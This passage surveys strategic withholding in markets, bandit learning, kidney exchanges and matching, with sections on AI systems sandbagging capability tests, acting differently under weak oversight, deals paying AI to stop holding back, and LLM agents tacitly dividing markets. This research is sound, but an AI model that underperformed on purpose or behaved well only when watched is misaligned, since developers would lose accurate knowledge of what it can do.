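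Güçlü and colleagues cap the expected total of these squared departures with a budget. If the budget is zero and the leader learns as well as possible, its worst-case regret grows only with the logarithm of T, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Once the budget exceeds that logarithmic level, regret grows in proportion to the budget until it reaches the order of T. A follower whose budget grows as fast as T can therefore keep the leader's average loss from shrinking towards zero.

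The proof relies on imitation, as Laffont and Tirole's does. If a leader could accurately distinguish two similar followers, one of them would have a reason to imitate the other.

Manipulation doesn't always hurt the leader. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which the leader's learning rule is biased and a small amount of manipulation moves the leader's estimate back towards the truth. The follower may also manipulate by doing more than its best action calls for, so only some of this manipulation is withholding.

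### Tests that decide what an AI system may do

AI developers face a related problem when they test a system to decide how much freedom to give it. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses sandbagging on such tests. Its central assumption is that a system can hide an ability but can't fake one. For example, a system that can find software flaws can pretend to miss them, but one that can't find them can't pass the test.

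In their model, an AI system chooses an action, represented by a number, such as how much of a budget to spend. The right action, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The system knows θ, but the developer can't write rules that depend on it. The developer wants the system to choose θ and loses the square of any error. The system prefers θ + b, where b is its *bias*. Its ability, c, is the highest action it can take. The developer sees only the ability the system shows in a test, then sets a cap on its actions.

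Suppose first that the developer knows the system's bias. A cap of *a* has an effect when θ is above *a* − b, because the system would otherwise exceed it. Raising the cap slightly does harm when θ is between *a* − b and *a*, where the system already does too much. It helps when θ is between *a* and 1, where the cap makes the system do too little. The harm and benefit balance when the two ranges are equally wide, which means b = 1 − *a*. The ideal cap is therefore 1 − b, or the system's full ability if that is lower.

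In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, more capable systems are more biased, with bias b = 0.4c − 0.1 for a system of capability c. The table shows the ideal cap for five levels of capability.

| Ability (c) | Bias (b) | 1 − b | Ideal cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.786 | 0.214 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

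The ideal cap rises with ability until c equals 1.1 − 0.4c, at about 0.786, and then falls to 0.7. If the developer used these caps, the most able system would do better by underperforming on the test to appear to have an ability of 0.786. The looser cap would reduce its average loss, measured from the actions it prefers, from 0.072 to about 0.045, but would raise the developer's average loss from 0.054 to about 0.056.

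To remove this motive, the developer must never tighten the cap as the ability shown in the test rises. It should also never set the cap above that ability. A system whose true ability is 0.6 can't use a cap of 0.8, so the extra room could benefit only a stronger system that held back in the test.

Bergemann and colleagues work out the best caps under these constraints, with two extreme cases:

- **If bias never rises with ability,** the developer can give every system its ideal cap and does as well as if it knew each system's ability. With b = 0.5 − 0.4c, for example, the ideal cap rises from 0.5 for a system with an ability of 0.5 to 0.9 for the ablest. Weaker systems would like the looser caps, but they can't pass the test.
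- **If bias never falls with ability,** the test is worthless. The developer does best with a single cap for all systems, which it could have set without a test.

In the example where bias rises with ability, the best single cap is about 0.75 if abilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. This cap is too loose for the most capable systems and too tight for those with an ability between about 0.75 and 0.88.

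In one intermediate case, systems of middling ability are the most biased. The developer then gives a range of systems the same cap but allows the most able more freedom, because they can prove their ability and therefore that their bias is low.

Laffont and Tirole's regulator would solve its problem if it could commit in advance to its later terms. Bergemann and colleagues' developer does commit in advance, but its test still fails when more capable systems are also more biased. The developer can't promise to ignore the test results and also use them to restrict the systems it trusts least.

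These results depend on strong assumptions. The developer knows exactly how bias varies with ability, but not a particular system's ability. Every system judges θ perfectly, and its bias lies between zero and the smaller of one half and its own ability. Abilities cover a continuous range. The developer can enforce caps on actions and considers no other restrictions, although caps are not always the best possible choice. Bergemann and colleagues describe the model as deliberately stylised.

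The assumption about bias matters most in practice, because a developer that doesn't know whether more capable systems are more biased or less biased can't tell whether its test is fully informative or useless.

Developers' safety policies often become stricter as a model's ability grows. Bergemann and colleagues quote OpenAI's policy of not deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a lower score leads to wider deployment, a system that acts as though it wants to be deployed has a reason to underperform. But these policies mainly require better safeguards, and once those are in place, a high score doesn't necessarily mean less freedom for the system.

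Research cited by Bergemann and colleagues has found that AI models can underperform when told that a high score will have unwelcome consequences. Bergemann and colleagues add that a system could come to behave this way without understanding its situation. If developers retrain or remove the systems they catch misbehaving, the ones that remain may be those that misbehave only when oversight is weak.

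A developer could use rewards as well as caps. If there are several systems, the developer could make each one's reward depend on what the others do.

### Paying AI systems to stop holding back

Some writers on AI safety propose offering AI systems something they value in return for honest effort, or for evidence that the systems' aims differ from their developers'. The offer might be money, computing time or a promise about how people will treat the system in future.

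Such offers face the same difficulty as Laffont and Tirole's regulator. A system that shows its full ability gives its developer examples of good work to train a replacement on. One proposal is to train the replacement this way after about a month of good work. Its author accepts that the system would want more pay, because it would know it was making itself obsolete. For much the same reason, Firm A needed a reward for revealing its ability.

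An AI system also has reasons to doubt a developer's promises. The developer controls what the system sees and can erase its memory, and the system can't go to court. The writers therefore suggest payments that the system can use immediately and that nobody can easily take back. They also suggest keeping promises to today's systems so that later ones have a reason to trust similar offers. The employer in Ekmekci and colleagues' paper similarly keeps its word to some workers because others are watching.

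The prospect of payment could encourage a system to hold back. A developer that pays for the value a system adds needs a baseline, and according to the proposals, it is unclear what this should be. If the developer uses past performance, a system that expects an offer can earn more by performing badly beforehand.

Another idea is to pay each system enough that it doesn't regret having helped. But a system with hostile aims would then be paid more than a system that was willing to help anyway. The writer who suggests this warns that, in the worst case, systems might adopt more aggressive aims to get a higher payment.

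The same writer would rather pay for important information than for ongoing work. For example, a system might provide prompts that reliably make other copies of itself misbehave. The developer could check these prompts immediately, but might need months or years to find out whether a system had done its best on a difficult research project.

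## Holding back to change who is chosen or matched

Some mechanisms decide who gets the next job or which patient receives which donor's kidney, rather than setting a price or target. An AI system that sandbags on a test holds back to influence one such decision. When a client repeatedly chooses among several firms, a contractor can influence a new decision with every job.

### Judging agents by what they deliver

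The standard model of the client's problem is the *multi-armed bandit*. The name comes from a gambler choosing among several slot machines, or arms. In each round the learner picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Trying a new arm may reveal a better one, but it uses up a round.

Researchers judge a learner by its regret. If always choosing the best single arm would have yielded a total reward of 700 over 1,000 rounds and the learner received 660, its regret is 40. A rule has *low regret* if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Some rules, such as EXP3, achieve this even when an adversary sets the rewards.

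In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) replaced the slot machines of the usual bandit problem with agents that have their own interests. The agent the learner picks produces something worth between 0 and 1, passes on part of it and keeps the rest. The learner sees only what it receives. The learner might be a client choosing among contractors or an investor choosing among fund managers.

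In their example, Agent 1 produces 1 each time the learner picks it and Agent 2 produces 0.8. The table shows roughly what each party gets per round.

| | Agent 1 keeps | Agent 2 keeps | Learner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents compete | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both deliver nothing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

If they compete, Agent 1 delivers slightly more than 0.8, which Agent 2 can't match, and the learner soon picks Agent 1 almost every time. If both deliver nothing, the learner can't tell them apart and picks each about half the time. Both agents gain from delivering nothing, although together they produce only 0.9 per round instead of 1.

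Agent 1 delivers nothing because if it delivered more, Agent 2 would respond by doing the same, and Agent 1 would then have to deliver 0.8 to get any work. If Agent 2 kept delivering nothing, Agent 1 could deliver 0.01 each time, win nearly every job and keep 0.99. This differs from shirking, where an agent delivers nothing because it is sure of half the jobs.

### How agents keep equal shares

The agents can easily enforce this arrangement if each can see what the others deliver. Each agent delivers nothing until another delivers something, and then delivers everything it produces from that point on. The threat of lower profits later deters cheating, as in other repeated games.

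Braverman and colleagues show that agents can also withhold nearly everything when they see only whom the learner picks. Each agent works out how likely the learner is to pick it next. An agent that has had fewer jobs than the other, and is less likely to get the next one, delivers a tiny amount, while the other delivers nothing. The learner's regret rises each time it picks the agent that delivers nothing, so a low-regret learner has to shift its choices until both agents have equal shares of the jobs again. If an agent still falls far behind, it starts delivering everything it produces.

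Agents can use this strategy against any low-regret learner, because it relies on the same response that keeps the learner's regret low. Low regret doesn't protect the learner's income either, because regret compares what the learner received with what the best agent would have delivered. A learner that gets almost nothing from any agent therefore has almost no regret. For a million jobs, the proof shows that the learner's expected total is at most about 61,000 under the tightest guarantee it covers, while competing agents would have delivered nearly 800,000.

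Equal shares work only if the best agent doesn't prefer to compete. If there are K agents and the best two produce μ₁ and μ₂ on average, the condition is

μ₁ − μ₂ ≤ μ₁/K

The left side is what the best agent keeps per round by competing, and the right side is what it keeps from an equal share of the jobs. The second-best agent must produce at least half as much as the best when there are two agents, and at least 90% as much when there are ten.

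Two agents that differ more than this can split the jobs unevenly. If Agent 2 produced only 0.3, Agent 1 would keep 0.7 by competing but only 0.5 from an even split. With 77% of the jobs, Agent 1 would keep 0.77, and Agent 2 would keep 0.07 instead of nothing. Braverman and colleagues prove that some split works for any two agents, but leave open whether this holds for larger groups.

### Whether agents would get there

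The theorem shows that an equilibrium that is bad for the learner exists, but Braverman and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not reach it and that other equilibria may be better for the learner. The strategy is also hard to carry out, because the agents have to know the learner's algorithm, calculate its next choice from the history and all follow the same plan.

Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2024) show in *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* that agents don't each need the full history if they can pass information to their neighbours in a network. The paper tests the strategy in a simulation with ten agents and 500,000 rounds. But the agents were programmed to follow it, so the simulation cannot show whether agents would discover it themselves.

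Hiding information from the agents can help the learner. In *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins (2023) assume that agents see only their own jobs, and argue that this is true on Uber and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In their model, an agent's payoff is what it gains from the jobs it gets minus the effort it puts in.

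Esmaeili and colleagues studied two common rules for choosing an agent. ε-greedy usually picks the agent with the best record and occasionally picks one at random. UCB picks the agent whose performance could plausibly be the highest given the evidence so far. Under either rule, if enough agents can reach the top level of performance, every equilibrium gives the learner at least that level. For example, if the top level is 1 and these agents average 0.6 without extra effort, four of them are enough. When many such agents hold back, at least one of them has a small share of the jobs and would gain by doing its best and taking the others' work.

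Agents that care only about how often the learner picks them have no reason to keep anything for themselves. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, studied such agents when they can exaggerate their results up to a cap on the total. UCB, ε-greedy and a third standard rule all keep regret low as long as the cap grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The danger to ordinary learning rules therefore comes mainly from agents that profit from what they keep and can coordinate.

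### Asking agents what they can produce

Braverman and colleagues propose a remedy for a learner that can commit to its rules in advance:

1. The learner picks each agent once. The amount an agent delivers counts as its claim about its average output.
2. The learner tells the agent with the highest claim what the second-highest claim was. It then picks this agent for nearly all the remaining rounds and demands the second-highest claim each time.
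3. If the agent ever delivers a different amount, the learner stops picking it for this work. If it always complies, it gets one more job and keeps everything it produces.
4. At the end, every agent gets a few jobs whose whole value it can keep. Higher claims earn more of these jobs.

The final jobs make honest claims worthwhile, because their number rises with the logarithm of the claim. In the example with two agents, if Agent 2 claims w, its first job and these claim-based jobs together earn it

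0.8 − w + 0.8 × (1.22 + ln w)

An honest claim of 0.8 earns it 0.80, compared with 0.72 for a claim of 0.5 and 0.78 for a claim of 1. Braverman and colleagues prove that honesty is each agent's best strategy whatever the others do. Agent 1 then delivers 0.8 per round and keeps 0.2, the same as under competition.

The remedy assumes that each agent pursues only its own earnings. Agent 2's claim hardly affects what Agent 2 earns, but it sets what Agent 1 must deliver in every later round. An operator that owned both agents would have Agent 2 claim zero, and the learner would receive almost nothing. An owner of two television stations could gain in the same way in the FCC's auction.

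### Why the learner can't get more than the second-best

No truthful mechanism can guarantee the learner more than the second-best agent's average output. The learner doesn't know how much better the best agent is, so that agent can pretend to be only slightly better.

Suppose Agent 2 produces 0.5 and Agent 1 produces 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 or 1. The learner wants to capture at least half of the difference between them. To discourage Agent 1 from understating its output, the learner has to give it fewer jobs when it claims less, but the learner gains nothing extra from the jobs that go to Agent 2 instead. Braverman and colleagues' proof implies that Agent 1 would need at least 50%, 75%, 92% and 104% of the jobs at the four levels, and the last figure is impossible. With enough levels, the same argument rules out capturing any fixed share of the difference.

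The regulator in Laffont and Tirole's model had a similar problem when Firm A imitated Firm B. The learner loses little if the second-best agent is nearly as good as the best.

### Rules that allow for mistakes

Dropping an agent after one bad delivery is risky. Esmaeili and colleagues analysed a similar rule and found that agents' occasional mistakes can make the learner's income collapse, even when every agent is honest. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its jobs will last only about 100 jobs on average.

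They propose combining the opening claims with a rule such as UCB, which gives an agent less work when its results get worse. In equilibrium, the learner gets close to the second-highest level of performance. No matter how the agents behave, the learner gets about as much as the best honest agent would deliver on average without extra effort.

Braverman and colleagues' remedy also requires an agent to deliver a fixed amount even in rounds when it produces less. This is often impossible. For instance, a shopping site that reports sales to an advertiser can hide a sale but can't make one up. In *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*, Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2025) designed a rule for agents that can't deliver more than they produce. The learner rotates among them, drops any whose average falls clearly behind and pays bonuses at the end. The more an agent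 withholds, the sooner it risks being dropped, so smaller bonuses are enough to make honest delivery its best strategy.

The bound on the learner's loss relative to the second-best agent also grows more slowly under this rule. If the number of rounds rises from a million to a billion, the bound rises about 40-fold, compared with 100-fold under the earlier remedy.

Threatening to drop an agent for good can hurt the learner too, because it loses the agent's future work if it carries out the threat. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (2024) makes this point about agents that misrepresent themselves to get picked. In *MESHA*, Li and Zhong (2026) study the same kind of deception on a hiring platform. The most efficient methods use candidates' profiles to decide whom to interview, so weaker candidates can coordinate false profiles that keep the best candidate from getting any interviews.

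Li and Zhong's method interviews all remaining candidates equally often and drops those whose interviews don't match their profiles. With eight candidates and 240 interviews, it would interview each candidate 10 times, then the best four 20 times each, and then the last two 40 times each. Their candidates are faking rather than withholding, but the same principle applies to any agent that could escape scrutiny through what it reports.

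### Choosing among language models

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to platforms that send users' queries to competing language models. Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, note that providers usually charge a fixed price per token, a short piece of text. Suppose two providers are equally good at a task. One charges 6 cents per token and has a cost of 1 cent, while the other charges 7 cents and has a cost of 4 cents. If they competed for the task, the price could fall to about 4 cents, because the second provider couldn't go lower without losing money.

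On one proposed platform, providers bid for queries and the platform scores the answers. It learns which providers meet the user's quality threshold and sends most queries to the cheapest of them. The price approaches the second-lowest cost among the qualified providers, so a provider can't raise its own pay by bidding above its cost. In experiments with Llama and Qwen models, the winner's profit margin ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the threshold. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) proposes a similar auction that settles payment after evaluating the answer.

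In Rontogiannis and colleagues' design, providers choose what to bid but not how well to answer. A real provider that could save money by giving slightly worse answers would have a reason to lower their quality until it only just met the threshold. The design also needs at least two qualified providers. If only one is left, the platform pays it the maximum price, so a company that owned the last two could profit by withdrawing one.

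### Hospitals that keep easy patients to themselves

Many people who need a kidney have a relative willing to donate but with the wrong blood or tissue type. In a *kidney exchange*, two such patient–donor pairs swap donors, or three pairs form a circle in which each donor gives to the next pair's patient. National exchanges find more matches than single hospitals can, but hospitals decide which pairs to enrol. *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2014) describes hospitals that enrol their hard-to-match pairs and arrange the easy swaps themselves.

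A hospital may withhold pairs because the exchange would treat fewer of its patients than it could treat alone. Suppose Hospital A has two pairs that could swap with each other. One of them could instead join a three-way exchange with two pairs from Hospital B, which have no other option. An exchange that maximises transplants will choose the three-way exchange, and only one of A's patients will get a kidney. If A keeps both pairs, both of its patients get kidneys, but the total falls from three transplants to two. Ashlagi and Roth call an allocation *individually rational* if no hospital could have treated more of its own patients alone.

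In that case, A doesn't need to change how the exchange treats anyone else. A hospital can also withhold pairs to get better matches for its other patients. Suppose seven pairs stand in a line and each can swap only with its neighbours:

B1 – A1 – A2 – A3 – B2 – B3 – A4

Two-way swaps can treat at most six patients. Suppose the exchange leaves out A4. Hospital A can then swap A1 with A2 itself and enrol only A3 and A4. The exchange now treats the most patients by matching A3 with B2 and A4 with B3, so all of A's patients get kidneys and B1 does not. If the exchange had kept the other matches the same, A would have treated two patients instead of three, because A3 would have lost its partner.

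Hospital B can do the same by swapping B2 with B3 itself. Whichever patient the exchange leaves out, one of the hospitals can gain by withholding. If both withhold, B1, A3 and A4 have nobody left to swap with, and only four patients get kidneys.

A rule that prevents all such withholding can lead to fewer transplants. *The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (2024) describes Ashlagi and Roth's theorem that a rule can guarantee at most half the maximum number of transplants if it is individually rational and never rewards withholding. This holds even when only two-way swaps are allowed.

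But this is a worst case. Ashlagi and Roth also show that in almost every large pool, an exchange can promise each hospital as many transplants as it could arrange alone while losing very few transplants overall. They propose a bonus scheme, somewhat like a frequent-flyer programme, that makes enrolling every pair close to an equilibrium when each hospital is small.

Hospitals do arrange many exchanges internally. *Mix and Match* (2010) cites reports from an American exchange that hospitals carried out internal swaps instead of the ones the exchange had assigned. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) found that 62% of US exchange transplants involved patients and donors from the same hospital. These internal exchanges often gave kidneys from easy-to-match donors to easy-to-match patients. A type O donor can give to tissue-compatible patients of any blood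 type, so using that kidney for a patient with many other options wastes it.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that fixing the market's problems would add 240 to 500 transplants a year to the current 800 or so. Withholding accounts for only part of this loss, because hospitals also avoid national exchanges over paperwork and the cost of testing donors. The share due to withholding is uncertain, because they could not reliably estimate from their data how much hospitals would change their behaviour if the exchanges rewarded them better.

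Existing exchanges reward a hospital according to how likely its own patient is to get a match. Agarwal and colleagues would instead award points for each submission according to how many extra transplants it makes possible, with a small adjustment. They warn that Ashlagi and Roth's scheme may be inefficient in practice because it is designed for a single pool of pairs, whereas real patients and donors arrive over time. Governments could also require hospitals to enrol their pairs, although Ashlagi and Roth doubt that such a law would pass easily.

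### Hospitals and schools that hide places

Hospitals that recruit doctors through a central match can hold back jobs by reporting less than their *capacity*, the number of doctors they can take. Schools can also hold back places. Tayfun Sönmez analysed this in *Manipulation via Capacities in Two-Sided Matching Markets* (1997).

Suppose City Hospital has two posts and Valley Hospital has one. City values Dora at 10, Emil at 4 and Finn at 3. Dora prefers Valley, while Emil and Finn prefer City. Valley ranks Finn first, then Dora, then Emil. Each doctor applies to their favourite hospital, and each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for. Rejected doctors apply to their next choice.

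If City reports both posts, every doctor gets their first choice, and City hires Emil and Finn, worth 7 in total. If City reports only one post, it keeps Emil and rejects Finn. Finn applies to Valley, which takes him and rejects Dora. Dora then applies to City, which takes her and rejects Emil. City ends up with Dora, who is worth 10, and an empty post, while Emil has no job.

City gains only because its rejection of Finn changes who applies. If Dora had stayed at Valley, City would have had only Emil, worth 4. If City can fill the hidden post after the match, it may gain even more by hiring Emil as well, for a total of 14.

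Having the hospitals make the offers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose Valley ranks Emil first, then Dora, then Finn. If City reports both posts, it offers them to Dora and Emil. Emil turns Valley down, so Valley makes an offer to Dora. Dora leaves City, which ends up with Emil and Finn. If City reports only one post, it makes an offer only to Dora. Emil then accepts Valley's offer, so City keeps Dora.

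To use either trick safely, City has to know a lot about what the doctors and Valley want. A market with few hospitals also helps. With many hospitals, a doctor whom City rejects may fill a vacancy elsewhere without displacing anyone, and City then gives up a doctor for nothing.

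## Do trained agents learn to withhold?

In most of the models so far, researchers worked out in advance what sellers, drivers or hospitals should do. A trained agent has to discover withholding for itself, from its rewards or its prompt. In simulated markets, agents often learn to withhold when one seller can raise the price alone. The evidence that they learn to withhold together is weaker, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

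### Electricity companies that learn from their earnings

Tellidou and Bakirtzis's *Agent-Based Analysis of Capacity Withholding and Tacit Collusion in Electricity Markets* (2007) reports an early experiment in which generating companies used a form of Q-learning to choose how much capacity to offer and at what price. According to Li and Tesfatsion, the companies learned to withhold capacity even when they could see only public prices.

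Li and Tesfatsion (2010), in *Co-Learning Patterns As Emergent Market Phenomena*, compared physical withholding (hiding capacity) with economic withholding (overstating costs). They simulated five companies, one of which learned while the others reported their true costs and capacities. The learner owned a 520-megawatt plant that buyers could not do without at busy hours. It earned $56,016 a day by reporting honestly. When it could hide up to 5% of its capacity, it learned to hide nearly the full 5% and earned $92,831 a day. When it could overstate its costs instead, it earned about $1.7 million a day.

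The other companies never changed their offers, so the learner needed no cooperation from them. One small rival's earnings still rose from $142 a day to about $253,000. Another's fell from $1,556 to zero because the grid operator had to shut it down to avoid overloading a line. On a congested grid, one seller's withholding can therefore hurt other sellers.

Li and Tesfatsion conclude that reporting inflated costs is much more profitable than hiding capacity. But the learner could report more than three times its true starting cost and could hide only a twentieth of its capacity, so the comparison was uneven.

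In their 2009 study, all five companies learned to overstate their costs, and the share of demand that could respond to price varied.

| Share of demand that can respond to price | Daily earnings of all five companies | Daily earnings of the 520-megawatt company |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,628,319 | $1,237,977 |
| 20% | $414,226 | $176,718 |
| 40% | $235,777 | $51,537 |
| 100% | $67,865 | $3,399 |

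Most of the drop comes with the first 20%. Some of it would have happened even if withholding had not changed, because buyers also bought less electricity as more of them responded to price.

The 2009 study also shows that poor learning is easy to mistake for withholding. In one version, companies could hide up to 5% of their capacity as well as overstate their costs. They hid about 2% on average, whether or not it helped them. Choosing at random would have given an average of 2.5%. Each company had 1,000 possible offers and only 100 days to learn, so it could not have tried more than a tenth of them. With fixed demand, the 520-megawatt company earned 58% less in this version than when it could only overstate its costs.

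In *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies*, Kell, Forshaw and McGough (2020) simulated the United Kingdom's electricity market in 2018, with 60 companies and 1,085 power plants. To vary the seller's size, they had a single learner set the bids for one company or for a group of up to six, while all the others bid their costs. Once the learner controlled more than about 11% of capacity, the average price rose by around 25%. Above roughly 35% of capacity, the price reached £170 to £220 per megawatt-hour, compared with £70 to £100 for smaller sellers. When bids could not exceed £150, the price stayed between about £60 and £80 whatever the learner's size.

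These thresholds are rough, because Kell and colleagues tested few sizes. They also rewarded the learner with the average market price, not its profit. They argue that the two are closely related, but a company can push up the price and lose sales. Their results show how far a learner of a given size can move the price, but are weaker evidence that it would profit by doing so.

### High bids without memory or foresight

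A high price in such a simulation may come from individual sellers' market power or from tacit collusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) tried to distinguish the two in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*.

Four trained agents each sold electricity from one generator on a grid with seven locations. Each generator's bid started at its true cost and rose with output, and the agent chose how steeply. An agent could therefore withhold economically, by bidding high, but not physically, by offering less capacity. Buyers took a fixed amount at any price, so high bids could raise the price or shift production to a more expensive plant, but could not reduce total output.

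Each agent trained for 100,000 rounds. After every round it saw its own output, its own profit, and the price at each location, but not its rivals' bids. The agents did not communicate when bidding, although the training method used information about the whole market to make learning more stable.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou ran 18 scenarios, combining three levels of demand, three levels of cost difference, and a grid with or without limits on its power lines. They compared prices with those in a market where everyone bids their true cost. Prices were modestly higher without line limits and much higher with them, especially when demand was high and costs were similar.

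The generators' capacities help explain this. Together they could produce 157 megawatts, and demand never exceeded 96. Any three had enough capacity to meet demand, so no generator was pivotal unless a full power line kept its rivals from reaching some buyers.

The researchers then studied three scenarios with line limits more closely. In each, prices were high, the agents' behaviour was fairly stable, and at least one agent could have earned more in the short run by changing its bid. The researchers forced one generator to make the bid that would earn it the most in the current round, and watched how its trained rivals responded.

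| Scenario | Rivals' response to the forced change | Response after retraining without memory or foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | All three cut their bids, then raised them again | Almost none |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two of three cut their bids, then raised them again | Almost none |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear punishment | No clear punishment |

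For the last column, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. If the threat of a price war had been holding bids up, this change should have lowered them, because an agent that can't remember the last round can't punish a rival for it, and an agent that ignores the future isn't deterred by punishment. But some bids rose, others fell, and in the medium-demand scenario they hardly changed.

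Most of the profit from high bids must therefore have come within the same round. This is ordinary market power, the kind a single seller has when its residual demand is steep. Buyers behind a full line have few other suppliers, and retraining the agents doesn't add capacity to the line.

But the punishments disappeared in the two low-demand scenarios, so they had depended on memory and foresight there. The researchers then let the generators take turns switching to their most profitable bid. In the low-demand scenarios, switching was profitable at first, but continued switching generally left the generators earning less than they had after training. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the outcomes in these two scenarios combine tacit collusion with market power, and attribute the outcome in the third to market power alone.

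In the third scenario, the generator that had to change its bid kept its extra profit and nobody punished it, so its training had evidently missed a better bid. Market power explains why prices were above cost there, but some of the agents' behaviour may have been imperfect learning. The three scenarios are also weak evidence of how common collusion would be, because the researchers chose them as the most suspicious of the 18.

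### Agents that choose quantities

The usual benchmark in a Cournot market is the Nash equilibrium, which already accounts for each seller's own market power. So if agents produce less than the Nash quantity, they are either colluding or have failed to find their best output.

In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that Q-learners generally produced less than the Nash quantity, though usually more than a full cartel would. They called this collusion. Calvano and colleagues later objected that output was about as low when the agents had no memory and ignored the future. Such agents can't threaten each other, so Calvano and colleagues saw the result as a failure to learn the best strategy.

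Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested whether language models would divide a market between them. Two copies of the same model each ran a firm that could make two products, A and B. The price of each product was $100 minus half its total output. In the main version, one firm could make A for $40 and B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. Each round, an agent saw its results and the market prices from up to 15 past rounds, and notes it had written for itself. It then chose how much of each product to make. The agents did not know that the game would end after 50 rounds.

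At the Nash equilibrium of this game, each firm makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other, for a profit of $1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, its most profitable output is 60 units, which sell for $70 each and bring a profit of $1,800. Either firm could then earn another $200 per round by also making 20 units of the other product, but only until its rival responded.

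In a run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the firms split the two products completely. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was 73% of its Nash level. The firms did not return to products they had abandoned. In one set of notes, an agent planned to watch for "sudden retaliation" by its competitor. The firms still divided the market when their costs were almost equal, at $49 and $50.

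Lin and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Many divided the products, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers. Dividing products can be harmless when each firm specialises in what it makes more cheaply, but it becomes withholding if a firm stays out of a profitable market to avoid provoking its rival.

The prompt may have encouraged the split by telling agents that producing little or none of a product "may be justified" if it was more profitable, especially when costs were high. One GPT-4.1 agent gave an innocent reason for leaving a market, noting that total supply was keeping the price below cost. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered returning to a market it had left. These notes suggest that some agents were following the instructions or reacting to current profits, and had no lasting arrangement with their rivals.

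### Large firms that cut back and a small one that expands

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) ran a larger set of experiments, mostly with GPT-4. Each agent chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its costs, up to 20% of its starting profit. They prompted it to maximise profit and explore a wide range of strategies, without giving it the price formula or revealing what kind of competitor it faced. Before each decision, the agent saw its own past choices and results, the market price and total output.

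In nine 300-round runs with two identical firms controlled by GPT-4, the average price over the last 50 rounds ranged from 110% to more than 180% of the Nash price. Some firms produced only half their Nash quantity. But when GPT-4 played against a simple program that always produced the Nash quantity, or one that always chose its best response to the previous round, it reached the Nash outcome in all three runs against each program.

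The market was unusually favourable to joint cuts in output. Buyers spent the same total amount at any price, so halving output doubled the price. With two firms at the Nash equilibrium, each produced 150 units at a cost of $0.50 per unit, sold them for $1 each and earned $60 after investment. If both cut output to 75 units, the price would rise to $2 and each firm would earn $97.50. In most markets, further cuts eventually lower joint profit, but here they would keep raising it.

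In the five-firm experiment, the firms had different costs and sizes, with Nash market shares of 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. In all three runs, the four largest firms produced less than their Nash quantities and the smallest produced more. Average prices were 12% to 32% above the Nash price. Every firm earned roughly its Nash profit or more, and the smallest earned more than twice its Nash profit.

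The smallest firm behaved like the outsiders in earlier sections, who expand when a coalition cuts back. Its costs were $0.95 per unit, so it made only 5 cents on each unit at the Nash price of $1. If the other four firms cut their combined output by a fifth, its most profitable response would be to expand from 50 units to about 134. The price would still rise nearly 12%, to about $1.12, and the firm would make about 17 cents per unit.

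Deshpande and Jacobson also replaced the largest firm with a program that always chose its best response to the previous round. This brought the price closer to the Nash level, and replacing the two largest firms brought it almost to that level. Results were similar with six firms: prices were up to 20% above Nash when language models ran every firm, and close to Nash when programs ran the two largest. Part of this effect is mechanical, because the two programs controlled 60% of the five-firm market and expanded whenever it was profitable, which made it much harder for the others to raise the price.

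### Learned restraint or too little exploration?

In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Abada and Lambin offer a simpler explanation for many of these results. They simulated learning agents that used batteries to buy and sell electricity. The agents quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive, but Abada and Lambin showed that too little exploration could produce them.

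The two-seller market from earlier sections shows how this can happen. The price is $100 minus total output, and each unit costs $10. Suppose two Q-learners can each produce 22.5 or 30 units, and neither has any memory or cares about the future.

| Own output | Rival's output | Own profit |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 22.5 | $1,012.50 |
| 30 | 22.5 | $1,125.00 |
| 22.5 | 30 | $843.75 |
| 30 | 30 | $900.00 |

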